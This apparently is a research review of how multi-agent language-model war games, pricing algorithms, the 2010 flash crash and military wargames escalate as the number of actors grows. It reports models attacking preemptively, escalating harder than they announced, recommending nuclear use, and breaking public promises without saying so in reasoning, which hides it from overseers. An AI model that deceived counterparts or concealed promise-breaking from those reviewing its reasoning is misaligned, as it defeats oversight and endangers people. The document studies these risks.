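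Chupilkin left out numbers so that the models would not do arithmetic on one arbitrary set of payoffs. He used four models: OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. Every agent in a game ran on the same model. Each model played 20 games per condition, for a total of 80 games with two agents and 80 with three. A game counted as a war if at least one agent attacked.

War broke out in 52 of the two-agent games (65%) and 65 of the three-agent games (81.3%). Only one agent attacked in nearly half of the two-agent wars, whereas more than one attacked in 51 of the 65 three-agent wars, and all three attacked in 33. The last column of the next table shows how often war would have broken out among three agents if each had attacked independently, with the same probability as in the two-agent games.

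| Model | War with two agents | War with three agents | Expected with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 99% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 88% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81% | 71% |

All four war rates rose, but each figure comes from 20 games, and GPT-5's increase is one extra war. GPT-5 and Gemini fought so often in pairs that their rates had little room to rise. Sonnet fought no wars in pairs, so its rate had the most room to rise, and it fought six in the larger games.

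After allowing for differences between the models, Chupilkin estimates an average increase of 16.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.7. The true increase in this set-up is therefore probably between 7 and 25 points. That range accounts only for random variation between games, so other prompts or models could give a result outside it.

### More chances to attack, or readier agents

A third agent can make war more common even if no agent becomes more aggressive, because there is one more agent that could attack. It may also make each agent more willing to attack.

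At first sight, the added chance that a third agent attacks explains nearly all of the increase in war. If two agents attack independently and 65% of their games end in war, each attacks 41% of the time. Three such agents would produce war in 79% of games, close to the 81% that Chupilkin found.

But that calculation wrongly treats the four models as equally aggressive. Two Sonnet agents never fought, so adding a third that behaved the same way wouldn't have started a war. GPT-5 agents already fought in 19 games out of 20. Doing the calculation separately for each model lowers the expected rate with three agents to 71%, which leaves a gap of ten percentage points to explain.

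The number of agents that attacked in the last period of each game helps explain it. The expected figures below again assume that each model's agents choose independently and attack as often as they did in pairs.

| Agents that attacked | Two agents: observed | Expected | Three agents: observed | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 games | 28 | 15 games | 23 |
| One | 25 | 26 | 14 | 14 |
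| Two | 27 | 26 | 18 | 24 |
| Three | – | – | 33 | 18 |
| Total attackers | 79 of 160 | 78 | 149 of 240 | 118 |

The calculation uses only how often each model's pairs went to war, and it predicts almost exactly how many of those wars had one attacker and how many had two. Two copies of a model share a tendency to attack, but they seem to choose independently within a game, even though they start from nearly identical prompts. Identical programs are therefore harder to trust than in the stag hunt where all copies made the same choice.

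The prediction fails with three agents. The share of agents attacking rose from 49% to 62%, and wars in which everyone attacked were almost twice as common as expected. Stronger correlation between copies can't explain this, because it would change how attacks cluster without raising the average. Chance is also unlikely to explain it, since the gap of 31 attackers is about three standard errors. Of the 13 extra wars, roughly five come from the additional chance of an attack and eight from agents that had become more willing to attack.

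Sonnet accounts for most of those eight. If Sonnet agents were equally likely to attack in both conditions, the chance of seeing no wars in the first 20 games and at least six in the next 20 would be about 1% at most. Chupilkin doesn't break down the number of attackers by model, but Sonnet can't explain the whole increase in attacks. Even if all three Sonnet agents attacked in each of its six wars, agents running the other three models would still have attacked 73% of the time in groups of three, compared with 66% in pairs.

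The reason they became readier is less clear. In a prisoner's dilemma, restraint makes sense only if an agent expects many more peaceful periods. With three agents, restraint benefits an agent only if both of the others also hold back, as in the earlier stag hunts.

The agents' written reasoning offers some support, but differences in game length skew the comparison. Chupilkin sorted the reasoning by recurring phrases and found that the share of entries about precaution or striking first rose from 28% with two agents to 34% with three, while the share about cooperating over an unknown number of periods fell from 51% to 41%. Agents wrote one entry per period, so a game that stayed peaceful produced ten times as many entries as one that ended immediately. Games that ended in war supplied about 16% of the entries with two agents and 39% with three. That difference alone could have shifted the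 shares, even if no agent reasoned differently.

### One decision, with almost no history

The first attack ends the game, so no agent has to decide what an attack meant or whether to respond. Each agent sees a record of its own past choices and reasoning, but learns what the others did only from the fact that the game is still going. In 59 of the 65 three-agent wars, an agent attacked in the first period, when there were no earlier periods to learn from. The experiment therefore tests the fear of being attacked first, and provides almost no evidence about misattribution, retaliation or build-up.

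A third agent may also make later wars more likely. Of the 29 pairs that stayed at peace through the first period, one later fought, compared with six of the 21 groups of three. Two of those wars began in period 10, which some Sonnet agents had described as a natural point for everybody to defect, though nobody had told them that the game would end there.

Chupilkin's description of the three-agent payoff ranking omits the case in which two agents attack the third. Eighteen of the wars ended this way, and it is the case that would matter most for coalitions.

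The comparison also does not cover games with four or more agents. It could be extended cheaply, and it should use more games. An experimenter would need about 280 games per condition to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between 71% and 81%.

In Chupilkin's experiments, telling pairs of agents that the game would last exactly ten periods raised the war rate by 35 points, more than twice the effect of adding a third agent. This took one sentence, and the real length of the game did not change. All 80 games ended in war, 60 of them in the first period. The agents reasoned backwards from the end. Since everyone would attack in period 10, there was nothing to lose by attacking in period 9, and so on back to the start.

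### When the agents can talk

In the last condition, the two agents could send each other public messages, and the rate of war fell from 65% to 42.5%. It fell from 90% to 50% for Gemini and from 75% to 30% for GPT-5 Mini, but only from 95% to 90% for GPT-5. Sonnet again had no wars.

Each agent chose its action and wrote its message at the same time, and the other agent could read the message only in the following period. Yet first-period wars fell from 51 to 33 when agents could send messages, so the agents must have been responding mainly to the prospect of talking. Only one of the 34 wars with messages began after the first period, so there were hardly any left to prevent once the agents could read each other's messages. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) is better suited to testing the words themselves, because each agent reads one short sentence from its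 counterpart before it acts. It also has agents deal with one counterpart at a time.

One GPT-5 agent proposed that either side should announce "ATTACK NEXT ROUND" one period before attacking, so that neither need fear a surprise. Another GPT-5 agent wrote that it was attacking now. Chupilkin did not test messages with three agents, where everyone would have to agree to a rule like the one proposed, and one agent attacking without that notice would be enough to break it.

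*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine language models kept publicly announced promises in six one-off games, such as sharing out a lake's fish or contributing to a common fund. In each test, a single model learned what it and the other players had announced, then chose its real action in private. On average, the models broke the announced promise in 56.6% of cases. That rate differed by only about one percentage point between groups of three and groups of five, and the study found no systematic trend in groups of up to ten.

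A larger group is less reliable, even though its size doesn't seem to make each model less honest. If every member broke its promise 56.6% of the time, independently of the rest, all the members would keep their promises 19% of the time in a pair, 8% in a group of three and 1.5% in a group of five.

The test may overstate the problem, because the models hadn't chosen the promises they broke and had no continuing relationship to protect. But most of the models usually didn't mention in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise, so an overseer reading that reasoning would have trouble catching them. The test included no groups of two, so the results can't show how going from two models to three affects their behavior.

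### Crises that go on after the first attack

In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, unlike in Chupilkin's game, play continues after a hostile act, and each side sees everything the other has announced and done on earlier turns. The players were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

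On every turn, both sides choose from a ladder of 30 actions. The models see only descriptions, but Payne scores the actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Nuclear threats and alerts begin at 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450, and threats of strategic nuclear strikes at 850.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in forecasting the rival's action | 85 points | 97 points | 149 points |
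| Actions that matched the announcement | 72–75% | 72–75% | 50% |
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

Even Claude's forecasts were off by an average of nearly twice the 45 points that separate a major conventional operation (80) from nuclear signalling (125). Payne nevertheless regards the models' forecasts as generally accurate. GPT-5.2 underestimated its rivals' escalation by an average of 43 points, while Gemini overestimated it by 55.

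At low levels of escalation, where Claude's announcements mattered least, 84% of its actions matched them. At middle levels, 70% of its actions were harsher than announced, and at high levels 60% were. Its rivals had this pattern in their records but failed to adjust to it. GPT-5.2 once identified the gap correctly but misread the intention behind it, attributing it to "poor self-calibration", as if Claude had been unable to control its own escalation.

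One game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini shows how past bluffs can lead to a wrong forecast. On turn 18, GPT-5.2 announced an action rated 350 but took one rated 80. Gemini cited the gap between GPT-5.2's announcements and actions when it predicted an all-out conventional effort for turn 19. GPT-5.2 instead announced and chose a nuclear campaign rated 725. Gemini couldn't take that announcement into account because both sides had to commit to their actions before seeing what the other had announced. The simulation's accident rule then turned the campaign into all-out nuclear war.

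Accidents of this kind affected 5% to 15% of nuclear-level actions, and 86% of the games had at least one. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war but reached that level twice by accident, and its rival had no way to know that these were accidents. If a third state had been watching, two governments would have had to judge whether such a strike was deliberate, and they might have disagreed.

Deadlines seem to have driven much of the escalation. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's escalation typically peaked at 175, and it lost every game against both other models. In games with a deadline, its escalation typically peaked at 900, and it won three quarters of them. But Payne attached deadlines to particular scenarios, so the stakes described in those scenarios may also have contributed.

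Only 27% of 285 conditional threats led the rival to de-escalate on the next turn. After a tactical nuclear strike, rivals backed down in 18% of cases according to Payne's main text, but 14% according to a table in his appendix. No model ever used any of the ladder's eight ways of making concessions.

The rules of the simulation encourage some of this. Territory shifts towards the side that takes the more escalatory action, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a big enough lead wins the game outright. A side that holds back while its rival escalates therefore loses territory automatically. Models that refuse to concede under these rules might be more flexible in a crisis where restraint had some chance of succeeding.

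All 21 of Payne's games had two sides, and he leaves crises with more parties to future work. In a scenario about the credibility of an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. In the same scenario, GPT-5.2 and Claude reached 575, and Claude and Gemini reached 850 within 16 turns. Changing the models changed the outcome from a standoff to the edge of nuclear war. An experimenter who added Gemini to a pair of GPT-5.2 agents and saw the crisis get worse could therefore not tell whether the number of players or the choice of model was responsible. Chupilkin avoided this problem by using copies of one model in each game.

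### The same question, asked five times

Any comparison between two and three agents also has to account for models giving different answers when a prompt is repeated. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, measured how often this happens. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them about crises in which a state has to decide how far to escalate. Eight models each answered every prompt five times, recommending one of a fixed set of options that were shuffled each time.

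In the crisis scenarios, a model gave the same recommendation in all five runs on only 43% of prompts. On 24% of prompts, the model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something milder in others. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent, with full agreement on 72% of prompts, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was the least consistent, with 25%. But Gemini also recommended actual nuclear use more often than any other model, in 1.9% of its answers.

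In a group of systems, this instability works like independent error. Suppose that a model recommends a nuclear option one time in five in a given situation, and that identical copies of it advise several governments. The chance that at least one government gets that advice is 36% with two copies, 49% with three and 83% with eight, although most copies would still recommend something milder on any given occasion.

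Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. This raised the share of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7, but had no significant effect on the other five models. Changing only the name of the state the model was advising had a much bigger effect. The average share was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Part of that difference may be reasonable, since real states have different nuclear doctrines, which the models sometimes cited.

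Chupilkin's agents did not represent countries, which removes one source of variation. But going from two agents to three requires a different prompt, and the new wording could cause some of the effect. An experimenter could test this by wording the three-agent prompt in several ways and checking whether the increase persists. The benchmark can't settle this because it consists of single questions, with no opponent to respond.

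New versions of a model can change its behaviour even more. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 standard games. Over four generations of OpenAI models, the rate of cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5%. The rate for Google's models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Newer models have already replaced the ones that Chupilkin and Payne tested, so the war rates they reported are probably out of date. The effect of a third agent could have changed as well. A model that attacks in nearly every pair can hardly attack more often in a group of three, but one that never attacks in pairs might behave as Sonnet did.

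### Larger groups without a pair to compare

Experiments with more than three agents predate Chupilkin's, but they were not designed to test the effect of the number of agents. The best known is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in which eight language-model agents each ran an invented nation and interacted over a series of turns. Most of the models escalated, and some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues summarise the escalation as sudden and following no reliable pattern.

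The eight-nation study had no two-nation version, so it can't show whether eight nations were more dangerous than two would have been. The models in Payne's two-player study used nuclear weapons in most games, which shows that language models can escalate without a third player. The two studies can't be compared directly because they differ in their models, rules and available actions. The models of 2024 are also several generations old.

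Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 multi-agent crisis simulations with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and scored each strike by its expected civilian casualties. The average score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so the agents became more tolerant of civilian harm as a crisis went on. Llama ordered 3.5 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, nearly four times as many as Gemini. Drinkall compared models and crisis regions, which doesn't show how a smaller group of agents would have behaved.

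The board game Diplomacy seems an ideal test. Seven players, each controlling a European power, make and break alliances, then move their armies at the same time. In one version they can negotiate, and in another, called Gunboat, they have to infer one another's intentions from the moves alone.

A program's moves can be hard to interpret. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects accounts from people who have played against such systems, including an expert named Zijlstra who faced Diplodocus, a program that Meta built for Gunboat in 2022. Zijlstra was playing Austria when Diplodocus, as Italy, moved into one of Austria's home territories early in the game. Experienced players would often consider that an act of war. Diplodocus repeatedly used strategies that such players tend to avoid, and it finished this game in a very strong position. When people and programs play together, they may follow different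 conventions about which moves are hostile, and a third player who sees such a move has to guess which convention the mover is following.

Ordinary language models can now play the version of Diplomacy with negotiation. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets them play without special training, and used it to study persuasion and aggressive styles of play. Larger models did best. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compares the tactics of models and people and examines which ones are associated with success. The game has two drawbacks for studying escalation. Its standard form always has seven players. Players also have to take territory from others to win, so an attack is a normal part of good play and can't be counted as a breakdown of restraint.

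Some experiments move from pairs to larger groups but change the game at the same time. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) starts with two-player games and then has three agents contribute to a common fund for ten rounds. Cooperation collapsed towards the end, as the agents increasingly made the same uncooperative choice rather than becoming confused. Chupilkin's pairs behaved similarly when they knew the final period, so the known ending may have mattered more than the third agent.

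Two further studies vary the number of agents properly, but in tasks where no agent has a reason to attack. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents complete tasks by requesting and sharing information, and an agent loses nothing by helping another. When the group grew from 10 agents to 20, most models finished more tasks in total but became less efficient. Gemini 2.5 Pro's efficiency fell from 99.8% to 73.2%, and o3-mini's from 95.4% to 46.8%. The agents had trouble keeping up with requests from so many partners. *CooperBench* (2026) gave coding agents separate features to build in the same software project, and their success rate fell steadily as the number of agents increased.

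These failures happened without hostility, so they could add to any effects of fear in a larger group. An agent that has to follow twenty partners may not read a message explaining that an intrusion was an accident, and would then go on treating the intrusion as an attack.

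## Evidence from markets and military planning

In April 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon raised the price of a biology book to more than $23 million, although nobody intended it. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) describes how he worked out the cause by checking the page repeatedly after a member of his laboratory tried to buy a copy.

A seller called profnath set its price once a day at 0.9983 times the price of another seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each cycle therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. At that rate, a price of $135 reaches $23.7 million in 51 days.

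Each rule made some sense by itself. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and needed a margin to cover buying a copy if someone ordered it. Neither program had an upper limit. The price peaked on 18 April, and the next day profnath's fell to $106.23. Bordeebook's then fell to $134.97, again 1.27059 times profnath's, so its rule was still running. A week later, The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011) reported that profnath had dropped out and that bordeebook was asking $956.98 for a used copy. Another seller had one in better condition for $197.67.

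Two such programs drive prices up whenever the product of their factors is above 1. Similarly, two nations in Richardson's model enter an arms race when the product of their reaction terms exceeds the product of their fatigue terms. Other sellers were offering 15 used copies from $35.54, but their prices evidently did not affect the two programs. The table shows what a third seller could have done if the programs had responded to its price.

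| Third seller's price | Price that the two programs follow | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Always $40 | Lowest rival | They stop at $39.93 and $50.74 |
| Always $40 | Average of both rivals | They stop at $47.81 and $55.79 |
| Always $40 | Highest rival | Up 27% per cycle |
| 1.270589 times its lowest rival | Lowest rival | Up 27% per cycle |
| 0.9983 times its lowest rival | Lowest rival | Down 0.3% per cycle |

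More than two sellers could produce even stranger results, as Eisen thought, but a third seller could also stop the spiral or reverse it. All five rows have three sellers, so the differences between rows come entirely from the rules the sellers follow.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. The SEC and CFTC, which regulate the share and futures markets, published the official account, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited version of the official summary.

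The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large companies and was then worth about $50,000. Traders were already nervous about the European debt crisis. By 2:30 p.m., the value of waiting orders to buy E-minis had dropped from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion |
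| 2:41 to 2:44 | Fast trading firms sell about 2,000 of the contracts they have just bought, and the price falls 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast firms trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, and the exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
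| About 2:51 | The fund's program finishes selling |

The fund had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using a mix of people and programs that took price and time into account. On 6 May, its program used only volume, with a target of selling 9% as many contracts as the whole market had traded in the previous minute. When fast firms passed 1,000 contracts back and forth among themselves, the program's target rose by 90, as though the market could absorb that many more.

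The program's own sales also counted towards the volume. If each contract it sold changed hands only once, the program would sell 0.09 more contracts for each one it had just sold, and this feedback would soon die out. For the feedback alone to keep sales growing, each contract would have to change hands more than 11 times within the minute.

Heavy selling alone does not explain the fall. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes when prices fell, and the other 40,000 in about five and a half minutes when prices rose. It therefore sold more than twice as fast during the recovery, when there were enough buyers.

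Individual shares had a separate crisis, which got worse after the E-mini had begun to recover. Many dealers' programs had paused automatically because prices had moved too far, and the dealers had to decide whether to resume trading. Some wondered whether their data were wrong, or whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about.

A firm that can't interpret the market is sensible to stop trading, but so many firms stopped at once that there were no real buyers for some sell orders. The only prices left for those orders were "stub quotes", placeholders that dealers post when they have to quote a price but don't want to trade. Over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of minutes earlier, some at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges cancelled these trades after the market closed.

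### What the fast firms did

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, studied records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. Over 15,000 accounts traded on 6 May, and the researchers classified 16 of the most active as high-frequency traders, which buy and sell constantly but hold little at any time.

In the published version, Kirilenko and colleagues report that these 16 accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them. Together with slower firms that also bought and resold within the day, they never held more than 6,000. As the price fell, longer-term sellers sold 30,000 more contracts than longer-term buyers bought, which was five times the most these two groups ever held together. The fast firms' share of trading was 29% that day, down from 34% over the previous three days.

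The published version also finds that the fast firms' trading pattern did not change when prices fell. This may count in the firms' favor, but a trading rule that does little harm on a calm day may still speed up a fall in prices. In the 2014 version, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that fast traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by taking the last contracts available at each price before slower traders could.

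How much the fast trading firms contributed to the fall in prices is disputed. Their sale of 2,000 contracts coincided with a further fall, but the published paper draws no conclusion about cause, since prices and holdings affect each other. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the regulators' findings had not convinced everyone in the business, and suggested that the rapid passing of contracts between these firms might be a misleading clue.

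Even the mutual fund's role is disputed. Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the fund never placed orders that would trade immediately against waiting ones, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which trade immediately.

The flash crash can't show whether sixteen fast-trading firms are more dangerous than two, because nobody can rerun it with fewer firms. It also involved an outside shock, an unusually large sell order in a market already short of buyers, whereas the bursts of volatility in the learning models arise without one.

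### Do trading pauses work?

The E-mini's five-second pause began automatically because waiting stop orders, which execute once the price reaches a set level, would have moved the price by more than six index points. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but the exchange didn't execute any. It then held an auction to set a new starting price. CME Group, which runs the exchange, told regulators that the E-mini reopened at about 1,056.5 and then rose more than 40 points.

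A pause may help because buyers in a falling market face something like a stag hunt. Each would buy if enough others did, but a firm that buys alone may lose money as the price keeps falling. An auction gathers their orders before any of them trades, so no firm has to go first. The 2014 version of Kirilenko and colleagues' paper recommended using short pauses more often for the similar reason that traders cannot gain by acting ahead of others while the market is closed.

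The share market had pauses too, but individual firms made many of them on their own. When one firm pauses alone, it withdraws its buy orders while everyone else's sell orders remain. A pause across the whole exchange stops selling as well.

A pause on one exchange can push selling onto others, so CME Group (2010) asked regulators to require similar pauses and uniform price limits across all linked markets. The regulators began a trial that stopped trading in an individual share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five minutes.

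The events of 6 May offer encouraging but limited evidence that the pause helped. Prices began to recover immediately afterward, but they had already fallen far enough to attract buyers, who might have returned without it. There was no similar market without a pause for comparison, since shares differed from the E-mini in many other ways.

Pauses could also be less effective when many firms use AI agents built on the same model. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary theoretical paper, Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue that adding more firms doesn't spread this risk. If each firm's agent independently had a 1% chance per day of dumping its shares by mistake, eight agents would almost never do so on the same day. But if a fault in the shared model also made all of them sell on 0.1% of days, they would sell together about every three years, whether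 there were eight firms or 800.

Nagaraj and Lee also argue that monitoring and circuit breakers can't reduce the risk of irreversible harm. In their model, only preventive measures reduce it, such as limiting how many firms depend on one model. They reach this result partly by assuming that no review can stop an irreversible action before it happens, which may not be true of a firm that requires a person to approve such actions in advance. The paper's numbers are illustrative, and calibrating them to real markets remains an open problem.

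### From flash crash to flash war

Paul Scharre, who co-wrote *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, has warned of a "flash war", in which automated weapons escalate a conflict as quickly as trading programs have crashed markets.

- **Speed.** CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, warns that if combat becomes too fast for people to follow, they might lose control of escalation and find it harder to end a war.
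- **Feedback.** Each side's actions are the other side's data. A patrol sent to see whether a rival is mobilising may look to the rival's program like mobilisation.
- **No shared view.** Traders on 6 May could see prices and volumes but not who was selling or why. Armed forces see even less of each other, because they hide what they have and what they know.

The comparison with markets fails in other ways, some of which make war more dangerous than trading. The exchange could stop all E-mini trading for five seconds because every trade went through its computers, but nobody has that kind of control over two opposing armed forces. Trades can also be cancelled after the market closes, while a missile strike cannot be undone.

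Other differences make a flash war less likely. Ships and troops take hours or days to move, and a person usually has to authorise an attack. If each response is 10% more hostile than the last, hostility doubles after about seven responses. That takes about seven seconds if two programs each respond in a second, but over an hour if an officer takes ten minutes to approve each response. But approval only slows the escalation unless the officer sometimes refuses. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan notes that people who can't understand the basis of a machine's decision may have little choice but to follow it.

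The foundation also distinguishes systems by how fast they have to decide. Programs that defend against cyber or electronic attack and some missile defences have to respond before a person could. The comparison with trading fits these systems best. Logistics vehicles and many drones act slowly enough for a person to stay involved.

### The sceptical case

*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that warnings about AI and escalation had rested on literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative wargames, and that nobody had tested them. In early 2023, CSIS ran two crisis games with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players acted for Green State, a nuclear-armed country whose ally was in a territorial dispute with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State.

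CSIS randomly assigned players to two groups. One received an estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, while the other learned only that Purple had some AI capabilities. Everything else was the same, and Purple followed a script that made it escalate every round.

In the first round, the groups did not differ to a statistically significant degree in which responses they chose or how severe those responses were. Most players in both groups combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and sanctions, and none relied on military measures alone. The groups also gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk in later rounds. They differed significantly in the third round, after Purple had attacked with conventional weapons. Players who didn't know what Purple's AI could do then chose a more aggressive conventional response.

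CSIS argues that AI could calm a crisis by giving leaders better information. It adds that wars are rare, so a program trained on past events would seldom predict one. But a program can respond even when it calculates that an attack is unlikely. If missing an attack is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, responding minimises expected harm whenever the chance of an attack is above about 1%.

The games are also too small to rule out a large effect. With about 15 players per group and a single yes-or-no choice, the groups would have to differ by about 50 percentage points for the games to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. CSIS acknowledges that the study needs more observations and a version in which the rival has no AI. People played one side and a script controlled the other, so no automated systems reacted to each other. The games tested whether people become more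 aggressive when they don't know what a rival's AI can do, which is a different danger from a flash war.

### RAND's wargame

In a game run by RAND, an American research organisation, autonomous systems contributed to escalation. RAND reported the game in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). However, RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation*, published the same year, argues that exaggerated forecasts have too much influence on debate about AI in war.

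The game set China against the United States and its allies, including Japan, in a future where both sides had many autonomous systems and players could choose how much autonomy to give them. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation recounts the main moves.

1. China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The United States used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI adviser. This had little effect because the carrier was not very modern.
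2. The United States and Japan held exercises with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous. China only watched.
3. China's AI directed a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans couldn't see the point of this, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship.
5. The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt submarines, and China shot down some of their unmanned aircraft. They then sank a Chinese submarine with a crew aboard, which caused the first deaths.
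6. China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, which took casualties and withdrew. China declared victory, but the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. The foundation's account points to two other causes. The American side could not interpret a move made by an AI. China may have thought it safe to attack unmanned ships and aircraft because nobody would die, but the other side's response killed a submarine crew.

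RAND judged the risk of escalation lowest when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, and highest when machines decide and people are in the line of fire. The American and Japanese side was closer to the safer arrangement, but this left China to decide when to escalate. A military that fears falling behind therefore has a reason to give its machines more control.

A single game can show how escalation could happen but not how likely it is. Other players might have ignored the blockade or spared the submarine. RAND would have had to run the same crisis many times, with and without autonomous systems, to measure the effect of automation. The game also doesn't show what a third independent power would do, since the United States and Japan acted together throughout.

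Both CSIS and RAND relied on games rather than recorded fighting between automated systems. RAND suggests learning from past cases in which autonomous systems engaged friendly or civilian targets. Those cases show that such systems can misidentify a target, but escalation would also require another system to respond.
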